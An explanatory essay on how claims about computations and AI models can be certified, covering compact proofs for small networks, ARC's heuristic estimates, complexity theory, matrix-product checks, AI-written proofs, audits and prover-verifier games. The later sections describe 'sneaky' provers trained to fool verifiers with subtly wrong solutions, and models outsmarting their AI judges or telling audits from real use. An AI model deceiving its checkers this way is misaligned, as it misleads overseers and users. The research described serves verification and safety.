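The shortcuts depend on knowing which parts of the network matter. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of *f* + *g*, and both depend on a number *y*. When *y* is 1, *f* is 0 and *g* lies between 9 and 11. When *y* is 2, *f* is 10 and *g* lies between −1 and 1. The lowest possible sum is therefore 9. Minimising *f* and *g* separately gives a bound of −1, because it combines *f* from the first case with *g* from the second. If we first add the average of *g* for each *y* to *f*, the total is 10 in both cases.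 The remaining variation in *g* can subtract at most 1, so the bound is 9. This works well only if *g* varies mainly with *y*, which someone has to discover by studying the network. Without adding the averages first, the guaranteed accuracy falls from 70 to 35 per cent.

Overall, shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. But among proofs of the same type and length, the bound tended to be stronger for models that the interpretation described more accurately. That supports using the bound to measure how good an interpretation is, although the relationship was loose (accuracy of description explained at most about 41 per cent of the variation at K = 4). The researchers also say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the network.

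### Small errors that add up

The network's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, or tables of numbers. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, accounts for nearly everything in the product and is about 620 times as strong as the next. The shortest proofs avoid the full multiplication by simplifying each matrix separately, but they must then bound the effect of what the simplification left out.

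The part left out looks like random noise, and in practice most of it cancels, but this is hard to prove. If we add 1,000 terms of size 0.01 with random signs, the total is typically about 0.3, but a proof that can't rule out that all the signs are the same has to allow for a total of 10. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides of a talk on this project, gives the true effect of the leftover part on the attention scores as about 1.8, and the bound that takes the least computation as about 97. With a bound that large, the guaranteed accuracy is close to zero.

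This happened in a single-layer network. In deeper networks, each layer can enlarge the errors of the one before, and the slides list their exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem.

### BlockCert

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applied a much weaker kind of certificate to real language models with up to three billion parameters. It takes one layer of the network, or block, and writes a substitute for it in a simple, explicit format. It then runs both on a set of prompts and measures how far their outputs differ. The certificate records these differences, the share of tokens on which they are negligible, and digital fingerprints of the files. Anyone can repeat the comparison and confirm the figures.

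In Andric's experiments, the substitutes have the same structure and weights as the original blocks, so the only errors come from running the same calculation in two different programs. As one would expect, a copy of the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama built entirely from substitutes predicted text as well as the original. The certificates do not show that anyone has understood a block, and they cover only the prompts that Andric ran. In the harder of two TinyLlama tests, those were ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. Andric openly calls the guarantee empirical, and it amounts to a test result that others can reproduce exactly.

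Andric also proved a theorem in Lean that could turn claims about blocks into a claim about a whole model. Suppose that, on every input, the substitute for block *i* is off by at most ε*ᵢ*, and that block *i* enlarges the difference between any two inputs by a factor of at most L*ᵢ*. Then each block's error is multiplied by at most the factors of all later blocks, and the total error is at most the sum of these enlarged errors. For two blocks, each with an error of at most 0.01 and a factor of at most 3, the total error is at most 0.01 × 3 + 0.01 = 0.04.

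For the five TinyLlama blocks that Andric analysed, the estimated factors were between 160,000 and 600,000. If all 22 blocks had similar factors, the theorem would allow an error of 0.002 in the first block to grow to more than 10^100 by the end. The largest error Andric observed was about 2. Even this bound is not a guarantee, because the theorem requires block errors that hold for every input, and Andric measured them only on the prompts.

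The certificates are more useful as documentation. Andric reduced the output of one MLP in TinyLlama to a third. By a simple keyword test, the model then refused 3 of 12 harmful requests instead of none and still answered the harmless ones. A certificate records exactly which change and which prompts produced that result.

### Giving up strict proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on finding the largest of K numbers, does not expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why. A proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including coincidences that never happen. Ruling out those coincidences requires proving that the leftover noise has no hidden structure, and such proofs are notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are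 zeros, although the digits look random and mathematicians expect it is true.

ARC wants to allow this sort of reasoning, which it calls a heuristic explanation. We assume no structure except what someone has pointed out, calculate a best guess on that basis, and revise it if someone finds more. ARC's estimates for the largest-number model came much closer to its true accuracy than the proven bounds did. But a best guess can be too high, so the user no longer has a guarantee.

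A good proof is short and has a tight bound. For heuristic explanations, ARC proposes a measure called surprise accounting, which expresses both qualities in bits. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so ten fair coins all landing heads have a surprise of 10 bits. The total surprise is the bits needed for the explanation plus the surprise that remains once we have it.

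ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations. If each output were a coin toss, this result would have a surprise of 256 bits.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
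| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so after the first observation each of the 256 results carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits. All the observations together show that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the circuit computes "A or not A", which is always true. Only this last explanation is also a proof. Because each observation takes bits to state, an explanation that lists many special facts scores well only if those facts explain a lot.

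### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes. Using as much computing as N runs of a network would take, a method should estimate the network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as averaging N random runs would. The practical aim is to estimate the probability of rare disasters. Suppose a disaster requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure makes them independent. The probability of a disaster is then 10^−18. Observing one by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, while three million runs are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

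The method would receive an explanation of the network in a formal language. The explanation could be as long as the network itself, and no person would need to understand it. A separate algorithm would write it while tracking the network's training. ARC does not require the method to be able to check the explanation, so that algorithm would belong to the trusted base, whereas a SAT checker can accept a log from anyone.

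Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except how it behaves. If someone had scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but a record of how its structure arose might still help, which is one reason ARC watches the training.

So far the method works for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate averages, variances and correlations layer by layer. For example, if a neuron's total input follows the standard bell curve and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, a formula gives its average activation exactly, as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically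 be off by about 0.006.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greater for rarer events. Wu and colleagues also proved, for certain kinds of neuron only, that the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width when the depth is fixed and the estimates are sufficiently precise.

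Random networks have no learned structure, so working with them leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is explaining that structure. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a competition to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard", and reports that the current method breaks down as networks get deeper. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of describing a network's structure and using it to improve an estimate. He adds that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

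### Honesty in a frontier model

The main objection to this approach is that nobody has proved that a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) has a property like honesty. The successful proofs concern a network with a few thousand weights that performs one trivial task, and even there the shortest proofs guarantee an accuracy much lower than the network's actual accuracy.

Jason Gross, who led the work on the largest-number model, said in *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. Developers might train a network further to remove noise. They might also base proofs on crosscoders, sparse autoencoders that read all of a network's layers at once. Such a proof would first calculate how well the network would perform if the crosscoder described it perfectly, and then bound the error by checking pairs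 of features instead of every input. The number of network runs would grow with the square of the number of features, so a million features would require about a trillion runs.

Gross and colleagues also argue that proving things about networks is hard because understanding them is hard. The digits of π are a reason to doubt this, since people can have a good explanation of why something is true and still be unable to prove it. If much of what happens in a large network is like that, better interpretability will not be enough to produce proofs, and ARC is right to look for something weaker. More capable AI provers would make proofs easier to find, but they cannot make the shortest possible proof any shorter.

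Another reply is that the method is useful even if it never reaches frontier models. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became a way of grading interpretations. If AI systems start to write many interpretations, people will need a score that doesn't go up just because an interpretation sounds plausible. The length of a proof and the tightness of its bound provide one. So far this works only for networks small enough to have such proofs.

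None of these replies defines honesty. The method can bound any score that someone can define exactly for an input and an output. One such score is whether the model named the largest number, but nobody has written one for honesty, which depends on what the model believes as well as what it says. For catastrophes, ARC plans to have other AI models judge the outputs and to estimate how often they would raise an alarm. A model smarter than its judges might find harmful outputs that they would miss, so even an accurate estimate of the alarm rate could understate how often the model's outputs are harmful.

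## Which tasks admit certificates

A claim can have an exact definition and still be hard to certify. The rules of chess define exactly what it means for White to have a forced win from the opening position, but nobody can give a short proof that White has one or that White doesn't. Complexity theory, which studies how much work problems take to solve and to check, explains much of the difference between chess and factoring, but not why nobody can certify a forecast.

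### Short witnesses

Complexity theorists call an algorithm polynomial-time, and count it as efficient, if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. They don't count an algorithm as efficient if its steps grow like 2ⁿ. P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate of polynomial length that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives factoring, jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku as examples of problems whose solutions are easy to recognise but can be hard to find.

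Nearly all complexity theorists assume that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson traces the question to a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most *n* symbols. Checking one candidate proof is quick, but for *n* = 1,000 there are at least 2^1000 candidates. Gödel wrote that if a machine needed only about *n* or *n*² steps, it could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions.

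An AI model can be useful as a prover even if this question remains open. It only has to find certificates for the problems people bring to it, which may not be the hardest in NP.

### Claims that something does not exist

The class coNP contains the opposites of the questions in NP, such as whether a formula has no solution. A "yes" means that something doesn't exist, as when a SAT solver reports "unsatisfiable". Most theorists believe that some of these answers have no short certificate in any format.

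Even so, particular kinds of absence claim can have short certificates. "This number is prime" means that it has no factors other than 1 and itself, and Dumas and Kaltofen (2018), in *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra*, describe a classic certificate for it. To show that *m* is prime, the prover supplies the prime factors of *m* − 1 and a suitable number *g*. For *m* = 31, the factors of 30 are 2, 3 and 5, and *g* can be 3. The checker divides certain powers of 3 by 31 and looks at the remainders:

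- 3^30 leaves 1.
- 3^15, 3^10 and 3^6 leave 30, 25 and 16. (The exponents are 30 divided by 2, by 3 and by 5.)

Together these results show that the powers of 3 first return to 1 at the 30th step. They therefore pass through 30 different remainders before repeating, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 30. None of these numbers shares a factor with 31, because if one did, later powers could never return to 1. So 31 is prime. For a large *m*, the prime factors of *m* − 1 need certificates of their own, but the full certificate is still short. A user who had such certificates for both factors of RSA-896 could check that they are prime and would no longer have to trust RSA Laboratories on this.

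### What a dialogue adds

A checker that can ask random questions can verify many more kinds of claims. Suppose a prover claims that a formula with 100 variables has no solution, which may have no short written proof. The checker can turn the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for every assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other assignment. For example, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and clauses joined by "and" are multiplied together. Adding up the polynomial over all 2^100 assignments counts the solutions. The sumcheck protocol, which companies use to prove that they ran a particular model, can confirm this sum in 100 rounds of questions. If the sum is 0, the formula has no solution.

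In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that dialogues of this kind work for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial space, which means using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation runs. This covers questions such as whether the first player can force a win in Hex on a board of any size. Writing down a winning strategy could take exponentially many pages, since it must cover every possible sequence of replies.

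But the theorem sets no limit on the honest prover's work. In the first round for the 100-variable formula, the prover has to add up 2^100 values. A machine that added a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years. If the formula has structure that a SAT solver can exploit, the solver may refute it in minutes, but the basic dialogue does not use that structure. Chess is no easier, because the prover would have to solve the game before it could hold the dialogue.

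Dialogues are practical when the prover's extra work is small. Dumas and Kaltofen point to protocols published in 2008 and 2013 in which proving a computation takes at most a constant or logarithmic factor longer than running it. The checker's work is nearly proportional to the length of the input, as long as the computation doesn't have too many steps that must run in sequence. These protocols reduce the work of checking something that somebody could compute anyway.

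The prover can also turn a dialogue into a file that anyone can check later. It replaces each random question with a cryptographic hash, a scrambled digest, of the input and its own earlier messages. The prover cannot predict the hash before fixing those messages, so it cannot easily tailor them to the question. Soundness depends on the quality of the hash function and limits to the prover's computing power.

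### Checking a matrix product

The result of a matrix multiplication can serve as its own certificate. To multiply two *n* × *n* matrices A and B by the schoolbook method, a computer works out *n*² entries, each a sum of *n* products. For *n* = 10,000 that makes 10^12 products. In the 1970s Rusins Freivalds found a much cheaper way to test whether a proposed matrix C equals AB:

1. Draw a list *r* of *n* random zeros and ones.
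2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by *r* and compare.

Each of the three multiplications is of a matrix by a single list, so a test takes about 3*n*², or 3 × 10^8, products. A correct C always passes. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) gives a small example of an incorrect C, where the difference between AB and C has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). If *r* is (1, 0), multiplying the difference by *r* gives (1, 0), which exposes the error. If *r* is (1, 1), the 1 and the −1 cancel and the error passes. The error also passes if *r* is (0, 0) but not if it is (0, 1), so the test catches it half the time.

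One test misses any error with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, the difference between C and the true product contains some entry *d* that is not zero. With all the other random bits fixed, switching the bit that multiplies *d* from 0 to 1 changes the total for that row by *d*, so at most one of the two settings can give zero. The probability that 20 independent tests all miss the error is therefore at most 1/2^20, which is just under one in a million. The 20 tests take about 6 × 10^9 products, or 170 times fewer than the schoolbook multiplication.

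If the checker works in a finite number system and draws *r* from all of it, one test can be enough, because the probability of missing an error is at most one divided by the size of the system. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on outsourcing language-model computations, explains this and also points out that the checker saves nothing when a matrix is multiplied by a single list, since the multiplication and the test each take about *n*² steps. A language model that writes one word at a time for one user does mostly this kind of multiplication.

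Better multiplication methods also narrow the advantage. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the work from *n*³ to about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had reached about *n*^2.371. Many expected the exponent to fall to 2. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI-written proofs lowered it to 9/4, and on 24 November another proof showed that it can go no lower (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). So the advantage of testing over the best possible multiplication grows only like *n*^(1/4), which is 10 for *n* = 10,000. If a method needed exactly *n*^(9/4) operations, a single test at that size would be about three times as fast as multiplying again, but 20 tests would be slower. No practical method comes close to that speed, so in practice the test saves much more.

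The saving depends on accepting some chance of error. Chen showed that a checker for real matrices that never errs, whatever C it is given, must do essentially as much arithmetic as multiplication itself. Chen credits generative AI with the core of the proof. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (Künnemann, 2018) gives a test for whole-number matrices that takes about *n*² time and never misses an error if at most *n* entries of C are wrong. That would suit occasional hardware faults, but a dishonest prover could change more than *n* entries.

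### Theorems and programs

A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical statement, and in 2026 AI models produced such proofs for famous open problems. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 groups of related problems. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 of the most prominent groups, 19 of which had a main result listed as proved in Lean. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well algorithms can approximate the best solution to an optimisation problem. Its proof fills 475 files. Another was the theorem that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. Its Lean files use scrambled names, which makes them hard for people to read but no harder for Lean to check.

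A reader of such a release can concentrate on the theorem's statement, which OpenAI puts in a short challenge file, separate from the proof. A tool called Comparator then confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement from Lean's three standard axioms. Maier read the challenge file for the 9/4 theorem and found it short and readable. The theorem covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, but not ones that divide. Strassen had shown in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems. Outsiders can rerun the check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from the website Go Check Yourself, describes rebuilding the proof's 592 modules and passing them through two separately written checkers.

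Some of the other manuscripts have no certificate. Xie describes one in topology whose verification involves about 1,700 lines of calculations, with no code supplied, so a specialist would have to check them by hand. In October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry, none of which had a formal proof, after someone found a sign error.

A certificate for a theorem may not give users what they wanted. OpenAI's proof that matrices can be multiplied in about *n*^(9/4) steps did not construct a method for doing so. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) supplied an explicit algorithm for whole-number matrices soon afterwards. A sound proof checker for mathematics also cannot certify every true statement. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with explicit rules and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

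Suppose a program starts at 1, keeps adding 2, and stops if it ever reaches 10. Running it for a year would not prove that it never stops, but the statement "the number is always odd" does. A checker confirms that 1 is odd, that adding 2 to an odd number gives an odd number, and that 10 is not odd. Programmers call such a statement an invariant, and proofs about real programs contain many of them. Alan Turing's work implies that no sound checker can have a certificate for every program that runs forever. In practice, this limit matters less than the work of writing specifications and proofs, because programmers usually have reasons for writing a program the way they do, and with effort they could turn those reasons into a proof.

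### Where the curve seeds came from

Historical claims seldom have certificates, but in October 2026 one claim got a very good certificate. Much of the encryption on the web relies on elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a number called a seed for each curve, and hashing the seed gives some of the curve's parameters. The NSA never explained how it had picked the seeds, so some people suspected it had chosen them to produce weak curves. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". If this had been true, the exact phrase would have been a certificate, but nobody ever found a phrase that worked.

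Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the seeds instead came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on a computer's clock. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the certificate consists of two numbers. The first, 871696354, is the computer representation of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The second, 1,842, is the seed's position in the sequence that follows. Anyone can start drand48 with the first number, cut its output into 20-byte pieces and compare the 1,842nd with the published seed. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own program to do this and paid out. He lists all the times and positions in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

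A match could not plausibly be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even with 10,000 positions for each second, there are fewer than 10^12 combinations. A 160-bit seed has more than 10^48 possible values, so the probability that any of these combinations matches a given seed by accident is below one in 10^36.

The certificate doesn't rule out that someone chose the time deliberately. Valsorda calculates that if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The best-known proposal for how it might have planted a weakness needed 70 bits. He could not explain why the NSA passed over about half of the seeds that seem valid. The certificate therefore establishes where the numbers came from and makes deliberate sabotage much less plausible.

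It was possible only because the event in question was a computation that people could repeat. Most historical events leave no such record.

### Claims about data and models

Many claims about AI models are statistical, such as "this model responds harmlessly to 97 per cent of requests". An auditor who wants to check this within a percentage point needs roughly 10,000 responses, and having experts score all of them is expensive. The model's owner can do most of the scoring, even if the auditor doesn't trust the owner:

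1. The auditor collects 10,000 fresh requests and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on them and returns a score for every response.
3. The auditor picks 300 at random, runs the model on them and scores the responses independently.

To raise the average by one percentage point, the owner would have to falsify at least 100 scores. A random check of 300 scores would have about a 5 per cent chance of missing all the false ones.

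Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) analyse this kind of spot check in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* and develop versions that need less communication. If *g* is the gap the auditor wants to detect, the number of responses the auditor must score grows only like 1/*g*, while the number of fresh requests still grows like 1/*g*². They prove that no dialogue can generally reduce the number of fresh requests when the requests come from real use. Their method also allows for honest disagreement between scorers, but if the two sides disagree about 1 per cent of the responses, it works only for gaps of more than two percentage points.

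The guarantee assumes that the model stays the same throughout and that the requests are a fair sample of real use. If the sample is fair and the auditor sends the requests in the same way as real users do, the model has no way to distinguish the audit from real use. Collecting a fair sample is difficult, and the checker cannot confirm by calculation that the sample is fair.

A user may also want to know whether a published analysis holds for a different population. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, consider analyses that ask a dataset a series of questions, each depending on the earlier answers. Such an analysis can fit accidents of the dataset, and the number of data points needed to prevent this grows like √*k* for *k* questions. In their scheme, the publisher releases the answers as a certificate. The user replays the analysis with those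 answers, then checks them all at once against a separate set of data. The answers were fixed before the user collected any data, so they cannot have been fitted to it, and the number of data points the user needs grows only like the logarithm of *k*. By a standard bound, about 1,100 data points are enough to check one average to within five percentage points with 99 per cent confidence, and about 3,800 are enough for a million averages.

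If the check succeeds, the result holds for the user's own population, whatever data the publisher used. Checking takes less data than running the analysis but about as much computing time, because the user has to replay it. The scheme covers only algorithms that use the data solely to estimate averages. If the algorithm makes random choices, soundness also depends on an idealised hash function.

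Two competing provers can help when checking a model's predictions is very expensive. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) describe a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact, where checking each prediction requires a laboratory experiment. Each prover reports the results of many experiments, and at least one prover is honest. If their reports differ, the researcher repeats one disputed experiment and trusts the prover who reported it correctly. But if the researcher insists on identifying the better model even when both are almost perfect, the provers may have to do exponentially more work. *Refereed Learning* proves that no general method can avoid this, so the scheme faces the same obstacle as Shamir's theorem.

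### Why some claims have no certificate

In the blog post *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagines a genie that can answer a question only by pointing to ordinary evidence, which would convince any competent person without their having to trust the genie. It could reveal where the missing Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 is, because people could go and look. Readers found questions that don't fit. One asked what evidence anyone could see, before a lottery draw, that certain numbers would win. Another pointed out that the plans that would solve climate change are not the same as the plans people would find convincing.

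The table compares claims of this sort with the ones that have certificates.

| Claim | Certificate | Cost of checking | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are factors of this number | The factors | One multiplication | Nothing |
| This formula has no solution | A proof log | Grows with the log, which can reach petabytes | A short certificate, in general |
| C is the product of A and B | C itself | About 3*n*² products per test | Complete certainty |
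| This theorem is true | A formal proof | Grows with the proof | Proofs of some true statements |
| This program never reads other programs' memory | A proof about the code | Grows with the proof | A specification of whatever else the user wants |
| The P-256 seed came from drand48 | A time and a position | A moment's computing | The NSA's reasons |
| The model is harmless in 97% of cases | The owner's scores | Thousands of requests, hundreds of scores | Proof that the sample is fair |
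| This is the tax you owe | A proof that it follows from the rules and the declared income | Grows with the proof | Proof that the declaration is complete |
| White can force a win at chess | None that anyone can produce | – | A short certificate |
| This code has no flaw | None | – | A specification |
| Sales will rise next year | None before the event | – | The facts |
| This research idea is promising | None | – | A specification and the facts |

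A task can lack a short certificate, a complete specification or the relevant facts, and each gap calls for a different remedy. Chess lacks only a short certificate, since its rules are a complete specification and contain all the relevant facts. For such claims, better proof formats, random questions and more capable provers can all help, as they have for SAT formulas and open conjectures.

The claim "this code has no flaw" lacks a specification, because a flaw is anything that users would object to if they found it. Someone who claims the code has a flaw can often supply a certificate, an input that makes the program crash or leak a password. To show that flaws are absent, the programmer has to say which ones to rule out, such as reading another program's memory, and then try to prove that those don't occur. Each added requirement makes the proof cover more, but no proof shows that the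 list of requirements is complete.

A forecast can have a clear specification but be impossible to check when it is made. "Sales next year will exceed this year's" will turn out true or false, but nobody has the facts yet. A forecaster can certify a conditional claim, for example that a certain model and certain data give a probability of 70 per cent, but that certificate doesn't show whether the model describes the market. A record of past forecasts, like a benchmark score, shows how often the forecaster was right, but not whether the next forecast will be.

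Even facts that already exist can be inaccessible to the checker. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems attach formal proofs to their answers, and they demonstrate this on tax calculations. Their proofs show that the tax follows from the published rules and a set of signed documents. The paper states that the proofs do not cover whether the inputs are authentic or whether the specification is right. An employer's signature would help confirm a salary, but the checker must then trust the employer too, and signatures do not reveal income that the taxpayer left out.

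Advice and research taste usually lack both a specification and the facts needed to check an answer. A patient who asks which of two treatments is better may not be able to say how many extra months of life would make up for severe side effects, and nobody knows how that patient will respond to either treatment. A scientist who judges a problem worth working on can't define "worth" precisely, and the evidence may take ten years to arrive. A measurable substitute for "worth", such as the number of later citations, would supply a specification, but for a different claim.

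A more capable AI model may forecast more accurately or give better advice, but a checker without facts about next year can't distinguish an excellent forecast from a poor one.

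## Tasks without an exact checker

A person can check many of the steps in a legal contract or a worked solution written in ordinary prose, but no program can check all of them exactly. For such tasks, researchers replace the exact checker with a person or a learned verifier, which is a model trained to check. Amit and colleagues' self-proving models have to satisfy a fixed checker that has been proven sound, whereas a learned verifier has to become sound through training, and a person can misread a correct argument or overlook a false step.

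### Prover-verifier games

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, together on yes-or-no questions. They rewarded the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answered "yes", whether or not that was correct. Both networks are therefore rewarded for a "yes" from the verifier when that is the right answer, but when the right answer is "no", the prover is rewarded only if the verifier gets it wrong.

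In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. The researchers had not programmed the networks to use coordinates as certificates. The verifier's rule also held up when they froze the verifier and searched directly for messages that would fool it. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers, however, were easy to deceive.

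The game works only if the players commit to their strategies in the right order. Suppose half the images contain a plus and the prover has to commit first. The verifier can then learn what each message implies. If the messages are informative, the verifier might put the probability of "yes" at 90 per cent for images with a plus and 10 per cent for the rest. The prover's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so its average penalty is 1.20. Uninformative messages leave the verifier at 50 per cent and reduce the average penalty to 0.69, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".

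If the verifier commits first to a rule such as "accept only if there is a plus at the stated place", the prover's best reply is to point to real pluses. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first, and does so before seeing the image, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the verifier is both sound and complete. If both players commit at the same time, a good protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

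### OpenAI's experiment

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family. The models solved grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers wanted the solutions to be legible, meaning clear enough that a reader would notice any error.

One model played two provers, a helpful one that was to write correct solutions and a sneaky one that was to write wrong solutions. Both were meant to get the verifier to accept their solutions. The flaws could be small, as in one sneaky solution from late in training. In the problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, so each flatmate pays $100. The correct quotient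 is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each pays $75.

Training ran in rounds, each with two phases:

1. The verifier, a much smaller model, learned to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover trained by reinforcement learning against this verifier, on a separate set of problems, with its role drawn at random each time.

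Both models started from scratch in every round. Only the verifier's examples changed, to include the tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers.

The prover's reward depended on how the verifier's score for a solution compared with the average for the prover's other attempts at the same problem. Suppose a solution scores 2 points above the average. In the helpful role, the reward is 2 if the solution is correct and −2 if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, the signs are reversed. Any solution that doesn't score above the average gets −1. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that gave every out-of-role solution a fixed penalty and otherwise used the verifier's score as the reward. This worked less well, apparently because the two roles developed different styles, which the verifier could learn to recognise instead of the error.

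### What the human judges could check

In the main human study, 75 paid participants had up to 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected about 16,000 judgements.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover on correctness alone. It became the most accurate but started to solve each problem in several ways at once, and later its text became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Participants judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately than the original model's. In the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, they were as legible as the original model's and correct much more often.

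But the helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give accuracies of 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the one trained only for correctness.

The results also depended on the verifier's size. Training went similarly for verifiers with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and the solutions were again hard to read. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the work at all, while a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.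 They could not rule out that other training settings would have helped.

The human evidence is weaker for sneaky solutions than for helpful ones. The paper reports that people found sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to judge, but this result comes from an earlier pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The human results for the equally large verifier come from the same pilot. The main study included wrong solutions, but none from the sneaky prover. It therefore shows that people could check a prover that was trying to help, but it doesn't test soundness, which concerns a prover that is trying to deceive them.

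### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and a second to make the reasoning legible. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. They train a translator to rewrite each solution, rewarding it for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier, while a "sneaky" translator argues for wrong answers.

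| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the accuracy loss in this experiment. But the models were small and old (the solver was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2), and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The ordinary game may also have done so badly because its prover had no room to work out the problem before writing the proof.

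Even a perfect translator reproduces the solver's mistakes. The solver was wrong on 43 per cent of the test problems, and on those problems the translator's task is to present a wrong answer clearly. The user still depends on the verifier to reject those answers.

### Neural interactive proofs

The 2021 game allows the prover a single message. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let trained provers and verifiers exchange several messages because, in the theory of interactive proofs, dialogue lets a weak checker confirm many more kinds of claim. They also showed that the link between equilibrium and soundness in the 2021 game can fail once some restrictions on the players are lifted.

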